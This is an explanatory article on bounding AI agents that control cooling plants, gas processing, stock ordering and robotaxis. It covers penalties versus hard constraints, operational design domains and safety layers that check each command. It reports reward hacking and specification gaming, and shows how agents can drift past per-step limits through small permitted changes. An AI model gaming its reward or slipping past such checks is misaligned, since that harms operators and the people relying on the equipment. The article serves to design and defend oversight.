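# Bounding and Overseeing AI Agents in Logistics, Automation and System Control

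## Agents that run equipment and supply chains

An AI agent is software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Companies have begun to let agents control cooling plants, gas-processing units, stock orders and parts of live computer systems. Much of this work involves operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A mistake can overheat a machine, spoil a batch or commit money to a supplier before anyone has checked the agent's decision. Engineers therefore bound the agent by limiting its commands, checking them before they take effect, and having simpler controllers that can take over and people with the power to intervene. The right bounds depend on what the agent controls and how quickly a mistake does harm.

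Two invented agents illustrate the mechanisms. Every five minutes, the cooling-plant agent reads the temperatures and electrical load in a data centre's server hall, and it may then change the cooling equipment's target temperature. The stock-ordering agent reads a warehouse's sales and inventory records and sends purchase orders to suppliers.

### The control loop

Most automatic control of equipment uses a control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how one works. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a switch or a motor, carries out the command. The process changes, the sensor measures it again and the cycle repeats. Returning the result to the controller is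 called feedback, and it lets the loop cope with disturbances that nobody predicted, such as a door left open.

Suppose the server hall has a setpoint of 22°C and its controller sets a chilled-water valve by the rule

valve opening (%) = 40 + 10 × (measured temperature − setpoint).

When the measured temperature is 23°C, the valve opens to 50%. More cold water flows, the air cools to 22.4°C, and the valve closes slightly to 44%. Industrial controllers usually add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing, but they work on the same principle.

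The cooling-plant agent changes the setpoint and never moves the valve directly. If it raises the setpoint to 23°C, the same rule brings the valve back to 40% at a measured 23°C, and the plant uses less energy. A supervisory agent is one that, like this one, changes setpoints or modes while conventional controllers do the moment-to-moment control. This arrangement is older than AI. NIST describes nested loops in which one loop determines another's setpoint, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A controller that recalculates once a second makes 300 adjustments between two decisions of the cooling-plant agent.

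Physical systems are harder to control when they respond slowly. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*, a product description from a company that sells AI agents for cooling, puts the lag in a liquid-cooled server system at three to five minutes, because coolant warms and cools slowly. An agent that changed the setpoint every minute could make three or four changes before the effect of the first showed.

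### Layers, and how fast errors unfold

A factory or data centre contains many such loops, with scheduling and business software above them. The usual way to describe these layers is the Purdue model, which a team led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University published in 1992. The industrial standard ISA-95 builds on it. The levels and typical time frames in the table are based on the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary*, and the errors in the last column are invented.

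| Level | What belongs to it | Time frame | A possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The physical process: air, water, machines | Continuous | A pump seizes and the flow stops |
| 1 and 2 | Sensors, actuators and the controllers that link them | Fractions of a second | A valve closes under full load and the temperature starts to climb |
| 3 | Operations: schedules, maintenance, stock movements | Seconds to days | A repair crew goes to the wrong pump and the fault surfaces in the next shift |
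| 4 | Business planning and logistics | Days to months | An order for ten times the stock needed arrives the following week |

Writers differ over details, such as whether the software that gives operators a view of a whole site belongs to Level 2 or Level 3, but they agree on the principle. In *Excerpt #2*, from his book on industrial cybersecurity, Mustard stresses that the levels describe functions rather than places, so moving a program to the cloud does not change its level. Lower levels have shorter planning horizons and must respond faster. He also derives a design rule from the model: each level must be able to run without the levels above it, and the physical process must either operate safely without its local controller or shut down. For a supervisory agent, this means that business software may choose the setpoint, but the loop that holds it must run locally and keep working if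 the connection is lost.

At the bottom of the hierarchy, people often have no time to react, so protection has to be automatic. In hazardous plants it includes safety instrumented systems, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state. Errors near the top leave more time to react, but they can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose the warehouse sells 40 units of an item a day, the supplier delivers five days after an order, and the company wants 60 units in reserve. The stock-ordering agent should then reorder when stock falls to 40 × 5 + 60 = 260 units. If it orders 4,000 units when 400 would be enough, it has bought enough stock for 100 days. If it also ignores goods already on order, it can repeat the mistake every day and place five such orders before the first lorry arrives. The delivery delay has the same effect here as the slow coolant in the server hall.

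Agents also reduce the slack that the upper levels used to have. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that the cycle of detecting a disruption, deciding, acting and learning once took days and can now close in minutes. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, so the claim of speed is partly a sales argument. But they also warn that a poorly governed system makes wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies whose agents use similar data may all rush to the same suppliers at once.

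### Three kinds of agent

Learned optimisers are the most established kind of agent. They take measurements as input and output numbers, usually setpoints. Many use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in a simulator first, and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward, for example for using less energy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings with the equipment maker Trane Technologies. The agent chose twelve setpoints and switched equipment on or off. The existing controllers tracked those setpoints, and the agent handed control back to the building's standard operating sequence when none of its available actions was safe.

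Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, installed several reinforcement-learning agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run acid gas removal, which uses a solvent called amine to strip corrosive gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions stayed in force. It then extended their control in three phases. The company reports that the process uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. The company describes these results as initial, and a detailed evaluation is still under way.

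These savings are hard to compare. The data-centre operator Equinix reports saving 900 megawatt-hours a year at one Frankfurt site in *The Sustainability Stack* (2026), but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures may be of little use for predicting savings at an operator's own site. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the research, finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms.

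Language-model agents, by contrast, read plant data as text and act by calling tools, which are functions provided by other software. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) built a simulated factory that places wooden blocks on plates, with six modules around a conveyor. Each machine function, such as moving a plate or inspecting a product, was available to the model as a tool. Before each decision, software gave the model an updated description of the factory and removed the tools that were physically impossible to use at that moment. The team set nine production challenges and ran each ten times. Two arrangements, a single agent controlling everything and a group of agents messaging one another, reached the highest mean success rate, 93%. A third, in which one agent coordinated the others, was the only one to solve a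 conveyor fault in all ten runs. The conveyor returned a success signal although the plate had not moved, and the coordinator sent plates around the blocked segment without a preprogrammed response to the fault.

Language models are too slow to hold a temperature or balance a motor. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) therefore place the language model above a controller that works in milliseconds, as a supervisor that revises goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes.

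Other agents place orders or change live computer systems. Many of them also use language models, but they act on business records and running software, where no physical control loop can correct an error. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) describes Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini model that manages inventory and hiring for a café in Stockholm, which the start-up Andon Labs runs as an experiment. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes the company's own account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, bought 6,000 napkins, and on some days missed the bakeries' deadlines, so sandwiches came off the menu. Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When the records of old orders drop out of that window,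 the agent can no longer see them. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* explains that the café is meant to expose failures of this kind. Its mistakes therefore don't show how often commercial ordering software fails. For computer systems, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents in October 2026 that will monitor industrial control systems and "recommend or initiate" corrective actions.

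### How much authority an agent has

"Recommend" and "initiate" are two levels on a scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, the software advises and a person does everything else, so it is not strictly an agent. At the German chemicals business Evonik Oxeno, for example, models suggest operating conditions within seconds, and operators review them before adjusting the plant. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, daily steam use in one distillation process was on average 6% lower after the operators received a dashboard based on the models.

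At the next level up, the agent prepares an action but takes it only after a person approves. In November 2026, GrubMarket, a US food-supply company, introduced an agent that turns suppliers' invoices into draft purchase orders. *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that staff can review each draft before they create the order. GrubMarket published no accuracy figures.

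When an agent acts under monitoring, its commands take effect at once while a person watches and can intervene. Fadhili seems to be an example, since Yokogawa reports that operators now intervene much less often, which implies that they still can.

At the top of the scale, the agent acts alone within limits that people set beforehand. FLUIX AI (2026) says its software directly controlled cooling at TenHats, a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, within bounds the operators chose, and never breached the site's service commitments over several months. The source is a vendor's press release, and its headline saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day comes from a model.

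Operators tend to give agents more autonomy gradually. Google's data-centre cooling system began in 2016 by recommending changes that staff carried out, and DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes its later move to direct control. Sight Machine (2026), which sells agents for factories, proposes the same path, giving agents authority over specific settings once they have proved reliable. Most industrial agents still have little autonomy. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* finds that they mainly coordinate work and recommend actions.

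Whether an agent can act without approval should depend more on the action than on the agent. An agent that runs a cooling plant might change a setpoint by half a degree on its own but need approval to switch off a chiller. An agent that orders stock might reorder packing tape on its own but send a contract with a new supplier to a human buyer for approval.

### Why an agent is harder to bound than a fixed program

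Plants have relied for decades on conventional automation, which also acts without people. Xia's (2026) doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, calls such a system an automaton, meaning that it follows predefined logic in a closed and predictable setting. An autonomous system, in Xia's terms, interprets its situation while it runs and works out how to reach an objective. Engineers can check an automaton rule by rule, but they can't check an agent this way because it has no complete list of rules.

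One problem is that a language model can give different answers to identical prompts. A learned optimiser whose training has stopped may be perfectly repeatable, but it can still respond oddly to readings unlike those it trained on. Du and Chan treat the value that a language model chooses, θ, as the ideal value θ* plus an error δ. If the controller below responds smoothly, the disturbance to its command is at most L × |δ|, where L measures how strongly the command reacts to the setpoint. In the server hall L is 10, so a setpoint that is wrong by 3°C shifts the valve by 30 percentage points. But Du and Chan can state the bound on δ only as a probability, which may leave room for rare, very large errors. They present the argument as a template for design and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

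An agent that usually completes individual tasks can still often fail to complete a series of them. If an agent had a 93% chance of completing each task, the average in the simulated factory, and its failures were independent, it would complete ten tasks in a row only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48).

The other source of trouble is the combination of individually permitted actions. Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, could order supplies and list goods for sale. Shop Association, summarising a New York Times report, recounts that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them as merchandise. Permitted purchases can also add up. An earlier Andon Labs agent, which ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, started with $1,000 and could place single orders of up to $80, as PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely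 by AI* reports. Twelve $80 orders would have spent $960 without breaking the limit.

Nobody can review such combinations one by one. If the stock-ordering agent has eight tools and makes six calls in a row, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences, before counting quantities, products and suppliers. Forbidding every sequence that no engineer has foreseen would be safe, but it would also rule out the detour round the blocked conveyor, which came from the same freedom as the seat covers. People can, however, list every tool and the range of values it accepts. Joakim Eriksson of the Swedish research institute RISE says in Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* that an agent is only as dangerous as its tools allow.

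## Stating what the agent is for and where it may operate

An agent's tools determine what it can do, and its owners use a purpose specification to state what it should do with them. The specification names the quantity to optimise, the constraints to respect, and the conditions in which the agent may run. EU law has a related term, "intended purpose", for the use that a supplier declares. Specifications for the two invented agents could look like this.

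| Part | Cooling-plant agent | Stock-ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to optimise | Lowest electricity cost | Lowest combined cost of surpluses and shortages |
| Constraints | Server hall stays at or below 26°C | Stock fits on the shelves, and spending stays within the monthly budget |
| Conditions for running | Outdoor temperature up to 35°C, electrical load up to 90%, no maintenance under way | Sales records less than a day old, suppliers delivering normally |

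Writing down only the first row is not enough. Yanisky-Ravid and Basri (2026), in *AI Compliance*, an opinion article for the supply-chain trade, point out that an order to cut costs leaves open which risks are acceptable. They imagine a logistics tool that picks cheaper routes without giving enough weight to safety.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Engineers can build a temperature limit into a learned optimiser's reward as a penalty that grows as the temperature moves further past the limit. Or they can make the limit a hard constraint, which rules out any action that would break it, however much that action would save.

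Penalties are common in building control. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a typical formula. In simplified form it is

reward = −ω × (power used) − (1 − ω) × (degrees outside 20–26°C, added up over eight zones),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1 and scaling factors make the two terms comparable. At ω = 1 only energy counts, and at ω = 0 only comfort does.

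A penalty for breaking the limit can be too small to deter the agent. Suppose that running the server hall 3 degrees too hot saves 10 euros an hour, and that the engineers set a penalty of 2 euros an hour for each degree above the limit. Overheating then costs the agent 3 × 2 = 6 euros an hour and leaves it 4 euros ahead, so it overheats the hall. This is the best solution to the problem as the engineers wrote it, not a malfunction. To make overheating unprofitable, the hourly penalty has to exceed 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.33 euros per degree. A penalty of 4 euros would work until the price of electricity doubled, when the agent would save 20 euros an hour by overheating and pay only 12.

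*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that the agent maximises the reward exactly as written and that a set of weights may not transfer to another setting. It describes the alternative of taking a requirement out of the reward and enforcing it outside the agent. In one design, the building's ventilation requirement holds regardless of what the agent has learned.

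The term "hard penalty" can be misleading. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains an agent on a simulated data centre, uses it for a penalty on temperatures outside 20–26°C, but combines that penalty with energy use in a weighted sum, so a large enough energy saving could still outweigh it.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the penalty weight on discomfort matters. It compares learned controllers for a building with model predictive control, a conventional method that plans using a model of the building. At low weights, the best strategy was not to heat at all, which left 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort, equivalent to a building being 10 degrees too cold for ten days. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 cut discomfort under the learned controllers by a factor of about seven, while energy use rose by 5% to 9%. Under model predictive control, the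 same change cut discomfort by a factor of only 2.2, and energy use rose by 3%. Each method could reach nearly the same balance of energy and comfort at some weight, but engineers would have to find that weight separately for each one.

Hard constraints also have a weakness, since the agent may start in a state that already violates them. If the hall is at 27°C when the agent starts, no action can immediately satisfy a 26°C limit, and the limit alone gives the agent no reason to prefer 27°C to 30°C. A penalty that rises with temperature gives it that reason. Engineers can therefore combine the two, with a penalty that starts at 25°C, a hard limit at 26°C, and a rule for what happens if the hall passes the limit anyway.

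### What a limit on the average allows

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a budget. The agent looks for the policy π, a rule that links each situation to an action, that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

At step t, rₜ is the reward and cₜ is the cost, such as the degree-hours above the limit. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives the distant future less weight. E is the average over everything that might happen, and d is the budget.

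A common solution is to train the agent on r − λc. Here λ works like the penalty in the earlier example, but the software raises it when the average of c is above d and lowers it when the average is below d. In the server hall, λ would rise past 3.33 euros without anyone calculating that figure, and if training continued, it would rise again when electricity became more expensive. The engineers only have to choose d, which they can state in degree-hours.

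The budget applies only to an average, however, so an agent can meet it and still badly overheat the hall on one day. Suppose d is 0.5 degree-hours a day. An agent that keeps the hall within its limit for 29 days and runs it 3 degrees too hot for five hours on the thirtieth uses 15 degree-hours, an average of exactly 0.5 a day. Running the hall 15 degrees too hot for a single hour on that day would give the same average, but could ruin the servers.

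A limit on the probability of a violation is stricter, but it still permits some violations. The cooling-plant agent makes 288 decisions a day. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, the agent causes about two a week. If the plant must never pass a limit, something outside the agent has to enforce that limit at every step.

### Meeting the stated goal and missing the intended one

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the method, cites a formal definition under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward, the one its designers had in mind. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward for providing coverage and hovers near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

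*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new. It distinguishes rewards that fail to capture the designers' aim from constraints that the designers took for granted and the system broke. Its example of a faulty reward is a household robot that is meant to tidy up but is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, so it might hide things under tables. The collection is good evidence that the problem occurs across many methods, but because it concentrates on surprises found during research, it can't show how often the problem occurs in warehouses or power plants.

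Engineers can create a loophole while trying to help the agent learn. Suppose they add a bonus for every degree by which the agent cools the hall and forget to charge it for warming. The agent could then let the hall heat up, cool it again and collect the bonus each time. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recalls a remedy that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The bonus should have the form

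F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ gives every state a score, s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. If φ is minus the number of degrees above the setpoint and γ is 1, cooling the hall from 24°C to 22°C earns 2 points and letting it warm up again costs 2. The round trip earns nothing. A bonus of this form can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Sometimes the formula is right and a single number in it is wrong. The stock-ordering agent faces a version of the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each unit short costs 9 euros in lost business and each unit left over costs 1 euro. An extra unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of needing it, times 9, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times 1. The two sides balance when the chance of needing it is 10%.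 The stock then covers demand in 90% of cycles, as the general rule gives directly:

share of cycles covered = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9.

If someone enters the shortage cost as 1, the rule gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the warehouse runs short in half of its cycles.

Suppose demand during the five-day delivery time follows a bell curve with an average of 200 units and a standard deviation of 47. The reorder level from the earlier example, about 260 units, covers demand in 90% of cycles, while a level of 200 covers 50% and leaves no reserve. Lowering the level from 260 to 200 raises the true cost of surpluses and shortages from about 82 to 188 euros a cycle. The agent, using the wrong shortage cost, calculates that the cost falls from about 65 to 38 euros. A manager who saw only the agent's figures would think its performance had improved. This is why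 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log the real measures of success separately from the reward, which for the warehouse means counting the orders it failed to fill.

### Agents that ask about missing information

An agent can help complete its own specification by asking questions. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built such a system for small businesses that manage stock without a trained analyst. A language model interviews the manager and fills in a table of twelve entries, including delivery time, storage capacity, the cost of running out and whether customers wait for missing goods or buy elsewhere. After each answer, the model updates the table, flags anything that contradicts an earlier entry and asks about whatever is still open. The interview ends when every entry has a value and no contradictions remain.

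Conventional software and a reinforcement-learning program calculate the order, not the language model. The conventional software tries pairs of numbers (s, S). Under each pair, the business reorders when stock, including goods on the way, falls to s, and orders enough to bring it back to S. The reinforcement-learning program produces an alternative policy. The system picks whichever policy scores better on cost and on how much the cost varies, and another language model explains the result to the manager.

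Duan and colleagues tested the system on 70 simulated businesses, with another language model playing the manager. They trained that model on 1,184 replies from 66 people who had acted as shop managers, so its answers were vague and sometimes incomplete, as people's are. Costs were on average 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, held the conversation and worked out the policy by itself. In a test with a bicycle repair shop, GPT-4o's replies included the storage capacity of 80 units but then recommended reordering whenever stock fell to 89. The new system detected a contradiction in the same manager's answers about what happens when an item runs out, and prompted the manager to clarify which version was right.

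Most of the saving probably came from the conventional optimiser rather than the questions. When Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the correct values in a file, it stopped exceeding the storage capacity, but its costs did not improve measurably, and the new system still beat it by 33.4%. Measuring what the questions add would require running the optimiser on incomplete answers as well, which the experiment did not do. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current models, so the gap may be smaller today.

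The interview can also miss errors, because a table can be complete and consistent but still wrong. If the warehouse manager mistakenly gives 1 euro as the shortage cost and never contradicts it, the agent has no reason to ask again. A plausibility check might catch the mistake. In the businesses that Duan and colleagues simulated, the newsvendor ratio typically lay between 0.8 and 0.9, following the research literature, so software could flag a ratio of 0.5 before the first order goes out. The agent also doesn't ask about anything that has no row in the table, such as a supplier's summer closure.

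### The operational design domain

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system is permitted to run. For driverless vehicles, the usual term is "operational design domain", which California's rules define as the conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate properly, including the area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day.

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the operating conditions that California approved for the company's robotaxis in November 2025. Within a mapped area, the cars may drive on all types of road, including freeways, at any speed limit and at any hour. They may drive in rain and fog, but may not operate driverless when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road. Waymo may narrow these conditions at any time, for example around certain road features. If a car encounters conditions outside the current limits,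 its software is designed to be able to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", typically a stop in a safe place.

The domain statement does not mention roadworks, so a freeway with a closed lane still counts as a freeway. Whether the car may use that lane depends on how the software interprets cones and signs.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. Its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times over two days in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update.

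*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes the Phoenix incidents to cars that did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area incidents, it says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause resembles the penalty that was set too low in the server hall, because the car weighs a closed lane against other dangers when it should rule the lane out. No choice of weights would fix a failure of recognition.

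The update was meant to address both. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October, including three on 5 November near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Around then, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, to keep them away from freeway closures. Three days after that change, on 9 November, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

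On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban remains until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 19 November Waymo filed a further recall over closed lanes. It was then still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

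It is not clear from these accounts why the narrower conditions failed to keep the cars out. One plausible weakness is that such a restriction depends on advance information. Infobae notes that the cars rely on detailed maps prepared beforehand, which sudden roadworks can make inaccurate. Waymo can keep cars away from a closure it knows about, but a car has to recognise newly placed cones for itself.

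Waymo's overall record is strong, however. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and the November freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so past miles may not reflect how the current car drives. The record is also compatible with the bar. As with the monthly budget for the server hall, the average can be good while one kind of violation keeps recurring, and crash statistics don't include cars that pass close to a road crew without hitting anyone.

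Like the fix for roadworks, Waymo's fix for school buses has fallen short. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). NHTSA has since opened another inquiry into cars that pass stopped school buses, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

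### When a system leaves its domain unnoticed

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the steps for safely handling an automated truck's exit from its domain as it drives between freight hubs. The software must classify the current conditions correctly, compare them with the permitted conditions, and conclude that the truck has left its domain. It must then carry out a manoeuvre that brings the truck to a minimal risk condition. If the domain excludes heavy snow and the software mistakes heavy snow for light, the later steps never begin. The paper therefore proposes that operators keep measuring how often the snow detector misses snowfall.

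An agent can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car recognised that the water on a flooded road might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, while it developed a permanent fix. Narrowing the domain can quickly keep cars away from a situation that their software handles badly, provided that someone can predict where the situation will arise.

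A vehicle that leaves its domain unnoticed may keep driving normally, so neither passengers nor remote staff see anything wrong. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) calls this an undefined state, in which nobody has established that the vehicle can still bring itself to a safe stop. If something else then fails, whether it stops safely may be a matter of luck. Near the edge of the domain, a vehicle could cross in and out many times without detecting it.

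A correct check against the declared domain can still miss a problem, because the domain differs from the agent's experience. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. Other situations lie inside the domain but outside what the learned model covers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains why engineers struggle to close this gap: they often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions the system will meet.

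The same problem arises with the cooling-plant agent. Its specification allows outdoor temperatures up to 35°C and electrical loads up to 90%. Suppose that the hottest days in its training data all fell at weekends, when the load was light. On a working day with 34°C outside and a load of 88%, both readings are within their limits, but the combination is absent from the training data. Separate limits cannot detect this, so a monitor would have to compare the two readings as a pair with the training data.

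Other conditions have no sensor. If a technician closes a valve by hand during maintenance, the agent may detect only that the hall is warming and keep lowering the setpoint to no effect. The rule "no maintenance under way" works only if the technician switches the agent off first, or if the maintenance schedule does so automatically. For conditions that sensors measure, engineers can set two thresholds to stop the agent from repeatedly switching on and off at the boundary. For example, it could hand over control at 35°C outdoors and take it back only once the temperature has fallen to 33°C.

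## Limits on what the agent can command

An agent can run in permitted conditions and still request a setpoint that no engineer would choose. A command limit is a fixed rule, enforced by software outside the agent, on which commands the agent may issue and how large or frequent they may be. Developers can tell a language model to respect a boundary, but the model has no reliable way to enforce it, as *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) points out.

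### One path for every command

Limits work only if the agent cannot bypass them, so engineers give it a single write path to the equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes one at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, for a plant that supplies very dry air. The agent sends each command to a safety layer, a program that runs a fixed series of checks and then writes the value to the controller or refuses it. The table applies the paper's checks to the two invented agents, with invented numbers.

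| Check | Cooling-plant agent | Stock-ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted settings | Target temperature only | Purchase orders to approved suppliers only |
| Allowed range | 19–25°C | 1–600 units per order |
| Recent human change | No command for an hour after an operator changes a setting | No order for an item that a buyer has ordered or cancelled that day |
| Step size | 0.5°C | At most 50% above the usual order |
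| Rate limit | 1°C an hour | 5,000 euros a day |
| Cumulative limit | 1.5°C from the value a person last confirmed | At most 1,000 units in stock and on order |
| Waiting time | 15 minutes | One order per item per day |

Suppose the setpoint is 22.5°C and the cooling-plant agent requests 23°C. The safety layer confirms that the setting is on its list and the value is within range, then checks whether an operator has changed anything in the past hour. Operators' changes take precedence because operators often know something the agent does not. Without this check, if a technician lowered the setpoint before working on a pump, an agent seeking savings could raise it again five minutes later.

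A maximum step size limits how much one bad command can change. If the maximum is 0.5°C, a bad command moves the server hall's valve by at most 5 percentage points. The minimum wait between changes gives each one time to take effect before the next. With a 15-minute wait, an agent that decides every five minutes can act on at most every third decision.

If the command passes, the safety layer writes 23°C to the controller, reads the value back and logs the command. Reading the value back catches commands that never reached the controller, but it confirms only that the controller stored the number. Someone still has to check the hall's temperature sensors to see whether the air temperature changed. The safety layer also logs refused commands, and the agent must not be able to edit the log, just as, in AWS's comparison, no company would let employees edit their own audit logs.

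The safety layer could trim a request for 25°C to the nearest permitted value instead of refusing it. This keeps the plant moving in the direction the agent chose, but an agent that doesn't check the result may plan its next step as if the temperature had been set to 25°C.

### Small steps that add up

An agent that raises the setpoint by half a degree every 15 minutes passes the step check and the waiting time on every occasion. Over a day, those two checks would allow a drift of

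0.5°C × 4 per hour × 24 hours = 48°C.

An hourly limit of 1°C halves the drift, to 24°C. The allowed range caps the setpoint at 25°C, but that range has to suit the whole year. A setpoint of 25°C may be harmless on a winter night but leave almost no margin below the hall's 26°C limit on a hot working day. Starting from 22°C, the agent could reach 25°C in a little over two hours without having a command refused.

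The cumulative limit closes this gap by restricting how far the setpoint can move from a reference value. If a person last confirmed 22°C, the agent can go no higher than 23.5°C until someone confirms a new value. The reference must not update automatically. If the software took the current setpoint as the new reference every midnight, the agent could raise the setpoint another 1.5°C each day until it reached the top of the range.

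Engineers could instead add up movement in both directions, which would also protect equipment from wear when an agent repeatedly reverses its commands. Raising the setpoint by a degree and then lowering it again would use up two degrees of the allowance, even though the plant is back where it started.

### The same limits for purchase orders

A cap of 600 units would block the order for 4,000 units described earlier. But if the agent ordered 600 units on each of the five days before the first delivery, it would buy 3,000 units while the warehouse sold 200. The cumulative limit therefore counts both stock and goods on order. With 260 units in stock, an order for 600 brings the total to 860. A day later, after sales of 40, a second order for 600 would bring the total to 1,420, so the safety layer blocks it.

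Spending needs limits too. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, describes a procurement agent that passes a $45,000 order to a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold. Smaller orders can add up, so a company also needs a daily spending limit. Even a limit of 5,000 euros a day allows 150,000 euros in 30 days, so the monthly budget has to remain in force. In the procurement example, the agent itself works out which rules apply, but ordinary code can compare an amount with a threshold without the risk of misinterpreting the rule.

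A list of approved suppliers takes another decision away from the agent. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run an online business, includes fraudulent suppliers that charge for a full order and deliver only part of it. Over a simulated year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent 17 orders to such suppliers and never compared its orders with what reached the warehouse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked one of them for a quote but never ordered from it. Approved suppliers can also deliver too little, so the ordering agent still needs software that compares each delivery with its order, the equivalent of reading back a setpoint.

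### Fourteen runs on a real air-handling plant

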